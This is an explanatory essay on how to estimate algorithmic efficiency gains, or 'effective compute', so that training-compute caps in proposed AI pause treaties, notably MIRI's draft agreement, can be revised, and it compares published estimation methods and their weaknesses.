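# Estimating effective compute to revise caps on AI training

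## Why a fixed training cap weakens, and what effective compute means

A training cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation developers may use to train an AI model. Proposals to halt the development of advanced AI often rely on such a cap because a developer can estimate a run's computation before starting it, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been trained. A cap set at a fixed number weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get a more capable model out of the same computation. One remedy is to state the limit in effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computation for those gains, roughly as economists adjust wages for inflation. The accuracy of this adjustment depends on how well we can estimate the improvement in training methods since an agreed starting year.

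### What the cap counts

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as it processes data. Each calculation in this process, such as one multiplication, is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and training compute is the total number of these operations in the whole run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish this total from the speed of the hardware. An Nvidia A100 chip performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so in a week at that speed it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

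The running example is a draft treaty from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that expects such a system, built with present methods, to cause human extinction. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. Further training of an existing model has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP, because dozens of models from before the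 agreement already exceed 10^24 FLOP and their owners have released many of them openly.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls these numbers guesses and acknowledges that nobody knows how much training compute would produce a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research on its own. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate training compute to a model's prediction error, don't answer this because they assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and because prediction error is hard to translate into real-world capabilities. Given this uncertainty, MIRI's team chose a limit below the training compute of the leading models of the day. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

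The numbers also had practical reasons behind them. The largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, with the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only a week to reach 10^22. The lower figure is therefore high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. The team also expected one to two years to pass before any such agreement took effect, and wanted to leave some room for better algorithms in the meantime. That room is small, because if methods improve 3x a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP a year from now would match a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP using today's methods, which is the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3.

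The thresholds therefore have to be open to change. Under the draft, a Coalition Technical Body, an expert organisation under a Director-General, proposes changes to an Executive Council. The Council at first consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto a change. To learn whether a threshold needs revising, the body may test models that developers have trained within the limits. Where inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General may change the FLOP thresholds at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. One government can thus undo an emergency cut by withholding consent. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps both the threshold numbers and the thirty-day power.

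The articles on thresholds contain no rule for how far a threshold should move when methods improve by a given amount. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a separate proposal for a pause, leaves the question to an expert panel that would meet regularly, with capability tests to calibrate the limit, but the panel would still need a quantity to estimate.

### From efficiency to effective compute

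Two trends make AI training cheaper, but only improvements in algorithms and data weaken a fixed cap on training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates hardware price-performance (FLOP per dollar) from algorithmic efficiency (performance per FLOP). Better algorithms and data weaken the cap because they improve the model that a run of 10^24 FLOP produces. Cheaper chips let more people afford that run but don't improve the resulting model.

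Fix a reference year. The efficiency multiplier, E, is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen since then:

E = compute needed in the reference year / compute needed now

If some level of skill took 9 × 10^23 FLOP in the reference year and takes 10^23 today, E is 9. The effective compute of a run is what the run would have cost with the reference year's methods:

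effective compute = training compute × E

Now suppose the parties agree on a cap in effective compute. A run is lawful if its training compute times E stays at or below that cap. Dividing both sides by E gives the limit that an inspector can check:

cap in FLOP = cap in effective compute / E

In the reference year, E is 1 and the two caps are equal. For MIRI's draft, the natural reference is mid-2025, because the team judged 10^24 FLOP safe with the algorithms of that time. If efficiency grows by the same factor g every year, E after n years is g^n, and the cap in FLOP shrinks by that factor.

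The size of g is disputed. Scher and colleagues use 3x a year, from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, gives published estimates from 3x to 60x. The table applies the formula to a cap of 10^24 effective FLOP. Its chip times are scaled down from MIRI's figure of 730 days.

| Yearly gain | E after two years | Cap in FLOP after two years | Time for 16 H100 chips to reach that cap | Time until the cap falls to 10^22 FLOP |
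|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^24 | 730 days | never |
| 3x | 9 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 4.2 years |
| 10x | 100 | 10^22 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 60x | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 5 hours | 1.1 years |

The rows differ enough to change what kind of rule the cap is. At 3x, the revised cap is still well inside the range that inspectors monitor. At 10x, it equals 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which the draft requires no report. At 60x, it is far below that threshold, so the treaty would forbid runs that nobody has to declare, on hardware that nobody monitors. The parties would then have to divide the reporting threshold by E as well. That gives 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP, about two and a half hours on a single A100 at full speed, which would defeat the aim of leaving hobbyists alone. Barnett argues that if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through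 compute would probably stop being feasible.

These rates come from years of unrestricted research, and the draft would impose restrictions. Article VIII bars work that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose systems, and the approved list keeps new techniques out of monitored runs. If both worked perfectly, declared runs would stay as efficient as they were on the day the agreement took effect, and the 10^24 cap would need only one correction, for efficiency gains between the reference year and that day. Illicit improvements would matter mostly below 10^22 FLOP, where no inspector checks the methods. MIRI concedes that its draft gambles on 10^22 FLOP being too little for a superintelligence, even with the results of illicit research. Efficiency can also jump suddenly. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models,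 by itself cut the compute needed by an estimated 7.2x, about two years of gains at the average rate. A body that revised the cap on a fixed schedule would not account for such a jump until the next revision.

Heim and Koessler define effective compute in much the same way, and they advise against using it in regulation for now. Effective compute is always relative to a measure of performance, and researchers haven't agreed on which one to use. Prediction error on unseen text is easy to measure and changes smoothly with compute, but it is a weak indicator of real-world impact. Benchmark scores are a better indicator, but developers can game them. Outsiders also lack the access to check the figures, and a model's effective compute is known only once the model exists.

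The conversion formula avoids the timing problem because no one measures the effective compute of a particular model. The technical body publishes a single E for everybody, and a developer only has to count FLOP to check whether a planned run is lawful. However, a developer whose private methods are better than E implies can stay under the cap and still train a model beyond the level the parties had in mind. Heim and Koessler's other objections, about the yardstick and access, apply fully to estimating E.

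### A threshold that triggers scrutiny, and a cap that forbids

Most compute thresholds that governments have adopted or debated are milder than MIRI's cap. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order. California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). *Beyond Training* (2026) tabulates the existing regimes and describes all of them as attaching obligations to training compute.

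Crossing such a threshold starts an inquiry. Heim and Koessler call it an initial filter, where compute is used to identify the models worth a closer look and evaluations are then used to decide which precautions are necessary. The regulator can lift any precaution that turns out to be needless. The filter can be crude because the evaluations that follow are more precise.

Underestimating E is riskier under a ban than under a scrutiny rule. Suppose E has reached 9 but the technical body believes it is 3. The body sets the cap at 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP when it should be 1.1 × 10^23, and a lawful run can now produce a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the reference year. Under a scrutiny rule, the regulator may still be able to order a review of the models that this mistake lets through. A ban is meant to keep a dangerous model from ever being trained, so acting after training may be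 too late. Barnett argues that states could not verify the deletion of every copy of such a model, and that a system trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a handful.

Overestimating E also does harm. The ban then stops harmless work, and evaluations can't show that the banned models are safe because nobody may train them. MIRI accepts that too low a threshold would throw away a huge amount of value, but considers that the lesser harm. This conclusion follows only if one shares its view of the danger.

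The draft provides some protection against errors in estimating E. Between 10^22 FLOP and the cap, inspectors can refuse a run and the technical body can pause one that looks worrying, so an underestimate doesn't automatically lead to a dangerous model. For overestimates, there are exemptions, for instance for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Both protections depend on people noticing the problem in time, and the monitored range narrows as the cap is lowered towards 10^22 FLOP.

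### Whether efficiency gains argue for a lower limit or a higher one

Better training methods give reasons both to lower a scrutiny threshold and to raise it. Heim and Koessler grant that lowering it at the pace of efficiency gains would keep it at the same level of capability. The case for raising it is that the same gains bring that capability within reach of startups and university groups, who would then bear compliance costs meant for giant firms, while the regulator would have many more files to read. Strictly, better algorithms don't help anyone afford more FLOP. More developers cross a fixed threshold because chips get cheaper, whereas a falling threshold catches more of them because it covers smaller runs. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator who raises the threshold to save effort accepts more risk.

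Another argument for raising the threshold concerns what the threshold is meant to identify. The AI Act defines the capabilities of concern by comparison with the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler infer that its threshold should move with the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly treats the 10^26 figure as a threshold that should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

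Neither argument works very well for a prohibition. When a hundred small laboratories become able to train a model that the treaty exists to prevent, their number is a reason to keep the limit low, because any of them could train it. And a cap can't rise with the frontier, since its purpose is to keep the frontier where it is.

The burden of oversight still matters here, but in a different form. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to spot than one of 10^24 on 1,000, which favours higher thresholds. Rivals who can't verify a low cap may not trust it. This limits how far a cap can fall and remain effective, though it doesn't make runs above the cap any safer. The draft's response is to restrict research so that the cap doesn't need to fall as far.

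One of Heim and Koessler's reasons for raising a threshold applies almost unchanged to a ban. They point out that efficiency gains set only the fastest pace at which a threshold might have to fall. If testing shows that models at the current limit are harmless, or if society gets better at coping with them, the limit can fall more slowly or even rise. New evidence about danger is a good reason to revise the numerator of the formula, the cap in effective compute, which represents how much capability the parties are willing to tolerate. That evidence doesn't affect E, which measures only how much methods have improved. If a technical body lowered its estimate of E to spare researchers, it would be loosening the treaty on its own authority while presenting the change as a measurement. Scher and colleagues meant relaxation to be difficult, and gave each member of the Executive Council the power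 to block it.

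## What counts as an efficiency gain

In 2019, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 for about $43,000. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched its scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 with a small open project, nanochat. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from fitting the software to the chips, and 8x from better training text. These are rough guesses, but they show that E depends on which gains the technical body decides to include. Cheaper hardware doesn't count toward E because the cap is on operations, not dollars. Fitting the software to the chips mostly doesn't count either, since it keeps the chips busier without changing how many operations the run takes. That leaves an E of 5 if the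 body counts only algorithms, and 40 if it also counts data. A cap of 10^24 effective FLOP would then become 2 × 10^23 FLOP in the first case and 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in the second.

The body could borrow a definition from the draft treaty, in which Scher and colleagues define the methods used to create frontier models as including architectures, optimizers, data selection, data generation and post-training (training after the main pretraining run). They exclude methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Inspectors would count low-precision operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers wouldn't lower a developer's count. But the definition doesn't specify whose computation belongs to a run, and several of the candidates below save compute in one place by using more in another.

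| Component | What the developer does | What happens to the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and optimizer | Changes the layout of the model's calculations, or the rule for adjusting its parameters | Training compute falls |
| Data selection | Filters text, or pays experts to write it | Training compute falls, human labour rises |
| Synthetic data | Trains on text that another model wrote | Part of it moves to the other model |
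| Distillation | Trains a small model to imitate a stronger one | Much of it moves to the stronger model |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards the model for correct answers after pretraining | A little more training gives much more capability on some tasks |
| Extra computation in use | Lets the finished model reason for longer | It moves to whoever runs the model |

### Algorithms and data

Improvements to architecture and optimizers are the clearest cases, because they lower training compute without requiring more resources elsewhere. These gains may be smaller than people assume. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data, such changes have reduced training compute by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. His figure includes up to 3x for designs that use only part of the model for each word, less than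 1.5x for five smaller changes, and 2x for tricks that he thinks the research has missed. He relies on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which found that most of the changes it tested saved less than 10x in total.

This is hard to reconcile with the 3x a year that Ho and colleagues found in 2024. Byrnes attributes the difference to inventions that save more compute in larger runs. Suppose the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of N at the scale of 2018 and 10N at the scale of 2025. Comparing models from the two years would show an extra tenfold gain, even if nobody had improved the algorithm in between. Such gains should matter less under a cap, because it stops runs from growing and methods from mid-2025 already include the transformer.

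Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and readers challenged his estimate. One listed fifteen techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that the experiments had not covered, including the Muon optimizer, which the reader estimated gives a gain of about 2x. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study deliberately stops in mid-2023. Byrnes then raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x. An estimate that changes this much after a few comments is too uncertain to set a legal limit, and this one mostly describes years before the treaty's reference year.

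Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having an almost identical architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he can tell.

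Other differences complicate the comparison. Qwen3's dataset was also larger, which takes more training compute, and other models generated part of it. Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence. As a test, he proposes training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with the same compute each time. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small-scale experiment along these lines. It attributes a 12x gain to data and a 3.7x gain to model design between 2019 and 2025, but it left out synthetic data.

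If Millidge is even partly right, an E that leaves out data would be far too low. But including data creates two problems. First, the gain is largest on the skills the data targets, so its size depends on which tests the body chooses and how it weights them. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for one exam, and he expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. Second, expert labour can replace computation. A government that pays thousands of specialists to write worked examples gets a better model from the same FLOP, and an inspector who counts only operations would not detect the improvement.

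### Whose compute a distilled model uses

In distillation, a developer trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger teacher. Synthetic data works similarly when an existing model writes the text a new one learns from. In both cases, the final run needs less compute because it builds on compute already spent on another model. Anson Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, cites DistilBERT, an early student of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Ho points out that savings like this depend on which training runs are counted, since developers usually report only the student's. Including BERT's own training brings the total to about 103% of BERT's compute, for a slightly weaker model.

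Suppose reaching a certain level of capability takes 10^24 FLOP with the best methods of the reference year. Before the treaty takes effect, a company uses 10^25 FLOP to train a much stronger teacher model. Generating training text with the teacher takes another 10^22 FLOP, and a student model trained on this text with 4 × 10^22 FLOP reaches the same level of capability.

| What the body counts | Compute for the student | E | Cap in FLOP |
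|---|---|---|---|
| The student's run | 4 × 10^22 | 25 | 4 × 10^22 |
| The same, plus writing the text | 5 × 10^22 | 20 | 5 × 10^22 |
| The same, plus a hundredth of the teacher's training | 1.5 × 10^23 | 6.7 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | about 10^25 | 1 | 10^24 |

The third row assumes that the teacher's training compute is divided among a hundred students. In the last row, the student takes ten times as much compute as training a model directly, so distillation saves nothing and E stays at 1.

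The inspectors have to count compute the same way as the body that estimates E. If the body leaves the teacher out, E is 25 and the cap is 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors who then add the teacher's 10^25 FLOP to the student's run will forbid every student of that teacher, however small. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the body counts the teacher, E is 1, but inspectors who look only at the student's run will allow the student 10^24 FLOP, which is 25 times what it needs to reach the intended ceiling. The teacher's own capability limits the damage somewhat, since distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but, as Ho notes, doesn't give access to a higher one.

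The strictest accounting rule comes from Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Under this rule, a distilled model's total includes the training of its teacher, and a fine-tuned model's total includes the computation used to prepare its data. The rule applies recursively, back to the point where a human significantly changed the input. This prevents a developer from splitting a forbidden run into several lawful ones, each of which produces data for the next. But inspectors would need to know the origin of every dataset, and public information often doesn't show whether a developer has used distillation.

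Counting the teacher also does little about teachers that anyone can already download. The compute that trained them has already been used, and a developer working in secret won't declare it. Safety depends on how much new computation a developer still needs to reach a forbidden capability. So E should leave out the compute used to train models before the agreement, while inspectors should count any teacher that a developer trains afterwards. The same rule has to apply to the reference year. Developers were already distilling models in mid-2025, so E should include only the effect of better teachers and better distillation since then.

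The draft treaty limits further training of a model from before the agreement to 10^23 FLOP. A student model distilled from it starts with fresh parameters, so under the draft's wording it counts as a new run, with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could close this gap for runs above 10^22 FLOP by keeping distillation off the list of approved techniques, but nobody checks smaller runs.

Researchers who estimate efficiency also disagree about distilled models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) excludes them from its main analysis because computation from other models may affect their scores. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls this unprincipled, since developers will by default use existing models to build new ones. For setting a cap, Scher's argument is stronger wherever strong teacher models are freely available.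 If their owners restrict access, though, including distilled models would overstate what an outsider can do.

It is also unclear how long distillation would keep raising E. One of Byrnes's readers argued that it gives a single jump, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, so the size needed for a given score keeps falling as long as teachers improve. He thinks this is the main reason running a model of fixed quality gets cheaper, a trend that *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates at about 3x a year after adjusting for competition and hardware prices. If Byrnes is right, a cap that works would gradually end these gains, because the best available teacher would stop improving.

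### Reasoning models and the cost of thinking

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It learned to do this partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer has a model attempt problems and reinforces whatever led to good answers. Byrnes lists this training among the changes that can't really be quantified as efficiency. A reader objected that a small model with such training can match a larger one without it, which is what we normally mean by an efficiency gain.

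In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) tried to measure the gain. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models and found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. They then divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The result, called the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more pretraining compute the older recipe would have needed to match o1. The gain was about 9x on PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and models, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

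Only about half of this gain came from training, and the rest came from the model thinking for longer. Ho and Berg could separate the two effects because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking. The effects multiply, so a total gain of 10x would mean roughly 3x from each. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text, which the user pays for with every question.

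These figures are uncertain because Ho and Berg had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built on, and they ignored other improvements made in the same period. The gain also varies greatly by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing. An E of 10 may therefore be reasonable for mathematics but far too high for prose.

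The part of the gain due to training belongs in E, because reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters and reduces the training compute needed for certain skills. The body must then count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or it would mistake extra compute for better methods. Public estimates mostly cover pretraining alone, which is a small error for most models but a larger one for a model like xAI's Grok 4, which used a lot of reinforcement learning.

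Letting a finished model think for longer gets more out of it, at a cost to whoever runs it, but doesn't reduce the compute needed to train it. The body still can't ignore longer thinking, because anyone who holds a lawful model can use it. Scher uses each model's score at its highest reasoning effort and acknowledges that this makes recent models look more efficient to train. He argues that thinking costs little compared with what many bad actors can spend, and cites an experiment in which AI-written software exploits cost about $24 per success. A critic replied that the cost of running models does matter for the hardest tasks they can usefully do today.

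*Keep the Future Human* deals with this by separately limiting the compute used to run AI to 10^20 operations per second. Without such a limit, the body could test every model, including those from the reference year, with the same large amount of inference compute. E would then rise when a new method uses that compute better, but not merely because the testers used more. The amount should reflect what a well-funded attacker could afford.

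### Catch-up progress and the most efficient developer

Scher distinguishes between two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the least compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, for a given growth in compute. We can measure catch-up progress directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure frontier progress, we have to estimate a counterfactual, such as what the methods of 2012 would have achieved at a scale nobody tried then.

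Catch-up may well be the faster of the two. Followers can learn from a leader's outputs, they know that the goal is attainable, and they often know how the leader got there. Scher finds catch-up of 16x to 60x a year for 2023–2025, compared with 3x a year in the 2024 study. Catch-up doesn't explain the whole difference, because the earlier figure covers 2012–2023 and leaves out post-training. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz similarly distinguish an access effect, where a given level of performance gets cheaper, from a performance effect, where a given investment buys more performance. Their measure also includes cheaper chips, so neither effect is a direct estimate of E.

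Revising a cap like MIRI's requires measuring catch-up progress, because many models had already passed its intended ceiling by mid-2025. The body therefore has to find the least compute now needed to reach that ceiling. An advantage of setting the cap below the frontier is that the body can observe this progress. If the parties set the cap above every existing model, nobody would have reached the ceiling yet, and the body would have to rely on the counterfactual.

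A working ban would slow catch-up, so the body should use past rates only to work out how far E has risen by the time the treaty takes effect. After that, it should measure E again rather than assume that E keeps growing as before.

The cap also depends on whose efficiency the body measures. Suppose a typical developer has an efficiency multiplier of 4 and the best has 20. If the body uses the typical figure to limit training to 10^24 effective FLOP, it sets the cap at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The best developer can then reach 5 × 10^24 effective FLOP, five times the intended limit. A ban fails if even one developer can exceed the limit, so an average is the wrong statistic to use.

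Gaps of this size are plausible. The reader who listed the fifteen techniques also compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two openly documented families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. The reader saw no obvious cause in Gopher's published description. Byrnes suspects better data, since Gopher's training set contained about twenty times as much text from books. Whatever the cause, a private laboratory in 2021 may have been 10x more efficient than public methods were in 2023. This is one informal comparison on one test, but it suggests that an estimate based on public recipes could be badly wrong.

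The reference-year figure must also come from the most efficient developer. If the body starts from a model that was trained inefficiently, it will count fixing that inefficiency as progress and overestimate E. A critic of Scher's analysis objected that the developers of models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods.

Using the best developer's E makes the cap too strict for everyone else. In the example, the cap falls to 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and a typical developer can only train a model as capable as one trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP in the reference year. The list of approved techniques could make the cap less strict for declared runs. Inspectors see the code and data for these runs, so the body could base E on the most efficient combination that the list allows. A developer working in secret wouldn't follow the list, so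 the body would need to know the best recipe that anyone has, including unpublished ones, to decide how small a hidden cluster inspectors must be able to find.

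## Estimating efficiency from published models and benchmark scores

The cheapest way to estimate E is to compare models that developers have already released. For each model, an analyst needs a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of its capability. If newer models reach the same scores with less compute, the reduction shows roughly how much methods have improved. The technical body wouldn't have to train anything and could update the estimate as new models came out. But developers choose how much compute to use and which scores to publish, and many keep their compute figures secret, so it is hard to separate better methods from other differences between models. Researchers have tried three main ways of doing so, and their central estimates range from about 3x to about 60x a year.

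### A scaling law with a time trend

The draft treaty's figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They measured capability by loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of a text. They gathered published results for more than 400 language models, from 2012 to 2023, on three standard text collections. About 231 models had all the necessary details, and the main analysis used fewer because it took at most three from any one paper.

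The method starts from a scaling law:

loss = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. L₀ is the error that would remain however large the model became, and A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimate from the data. A larger model shrinks the middle term, and more text shrinks the last one.

The next step brings in time. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods work like extra parameters and extra text, and that both extras grow by a constant percentage each year. After t years:

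effective parameters = N × e^(p × t)

effective data = D × e^(q × t)

Effective parameters and effective data replace N and D in the scaling law, and their growth rates, p and q, are chosen to best explain why newer models have a lower loss than older ones of the same size. Training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two growth rates add, and E after t years is e^((p + q) × t). If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 15 months, for example, effective compute would double every 7.5 months.

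The median doubling time across the versions of the formula they compared is also 7.5 months, or efficiency growth of 3x a year. Their preferred version gives 6.1 months, or about 4x a year, with a 90% interval of roughly 2x to 12x. Epoch AI gives a much wider interval for the headline figure, 1.5x to 64x a year. After one year, a cap of 10^24 effective FLOP would fall to 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the bottom of that interval and to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP at the top.

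The estimate also has limits that a better fit wouldn't remove. It covers only pretraining, and its data end two years before the treaty's reference year. Over the full period from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a saving of about 22,000x, but Ho and colleagues found no saving as large as 10,000x in their data. They point out that early researchers are unlikely to have trained very large models, so nobody could have observed such a saving, but the 22,000x figure is still an extrapolation. Official summaries still rely on work of this age. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, takes its rate of roughly 2x to 6x a year from a 2024 study.

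### When laboratories differ in quality

The time trend assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could badly bias the result, because laboratories know how good their methods are when they decide how much compute and data to use.

His argument is easiest to follow with data alone. The estimated rate of progress is then a fraction:

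q = yearly fall in log loss with the amount of data held fixed / β

β describes how much extra data helps. Suppose that laboratories with excellent methods don't bother to collect huge datasets, since they are already ahead. Models trained on little data will then look surprisingly good, and the fit will conclude that data hardly matters, so β comes out too small. Dividing by a small β gives a large q, and the estimate of progress is too high. The opposite can happen as well. If the laboratories with the largest datasets also have the best methods, the fit gives data the credit for both, β comes out too large, and the estimate of progress is too low.

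Whitfill doesn't claim to know which of these happens in practice, but he offers one piece of evidence. In experiments that varied only the amounts of data and compute, β was about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. If selection explained the entire difference, and the numerator were right, the true growth rate would be about a ninth as fast. The overall figure of 3x a year would become 3^(1/9), a gain of only 13% a year. After two years, the cap would be 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 1.1 × 10^23 at the original rate.

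Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates but an assumed spread of laboratory quality. With true progress set at 45% a year, the method estimated 16.5% when quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on the spread he chose. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, has since written for Epoch AI that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

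Laboratories differ a lot in how efficiently they use compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They regressed each score on the model's compute, release period and developer. The developer term captures any lasting advantage one company has over another. They found that small developers would have needed 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same results, and 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

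After the regression accounts for differences between developers, the remaining gain over time is the progress they all shared. Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789, and moving from the earliest release period to the latest raised them by 0.692. The shared progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. Measured between the midpoints of those periods, this is around 3.5x a year, close to the 2024 figure and far from Whitfill's 13%.

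That agreement is less reassuring than it looks. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression on the 122 models from major developers, the corresponding numbers were 0.885 and 0.307. Those imply a shared gain of only 2.2x over the whole period, with an error range that includes no gain. The developer term also can't correct for differences among one company's models, so Whitfill's bias can arise again there. The study leaves out reasoning models, which account for much of the progress since late 2024.

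### The cheapest model at each level of capability

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only models that set a record for low training compute, rather than averages. He takes capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For a given score, he lists the models that reached it in order of release and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. He then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score. He repeats this for scores five points apart and combines the slopes.

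The method requires no assumptions about scaling laws and measures catch-up progress directly. But each line is based on very few models, as a selection of Scher's results shows.

| Index score | Record holders on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70x |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9x |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17x |
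| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2x |

Scher's weighted average of the slopes is about 60x a year, and their median is 16x. He chose the weights by judgement and set them to zero for scores of 50 and above. Using only the compute figures that Epoch AI is confident about lowers the two estimates to 47x and 13x. He expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

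As a check, he compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That works out to an efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year, although a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

Scher also tested the objection that wasteful models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had inflated his results. When he reran the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic who had raised the objection accepted that it was wrong, but noted that a drop from about 60x to 44x was large, given that it probably came from removing one influential model, Grok 3.

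The critic also objected to how widely the results varied. Depending on the score and on which compute estimates Scher included, the yearly fall ranged from 1.2x to figures with sixteen zeros, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number, but argued that the results were still informative because even the lower ones were mostly above the 3x he had believed before. He also accepted that newer models are more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time, both of which would make progress look faster than it is.

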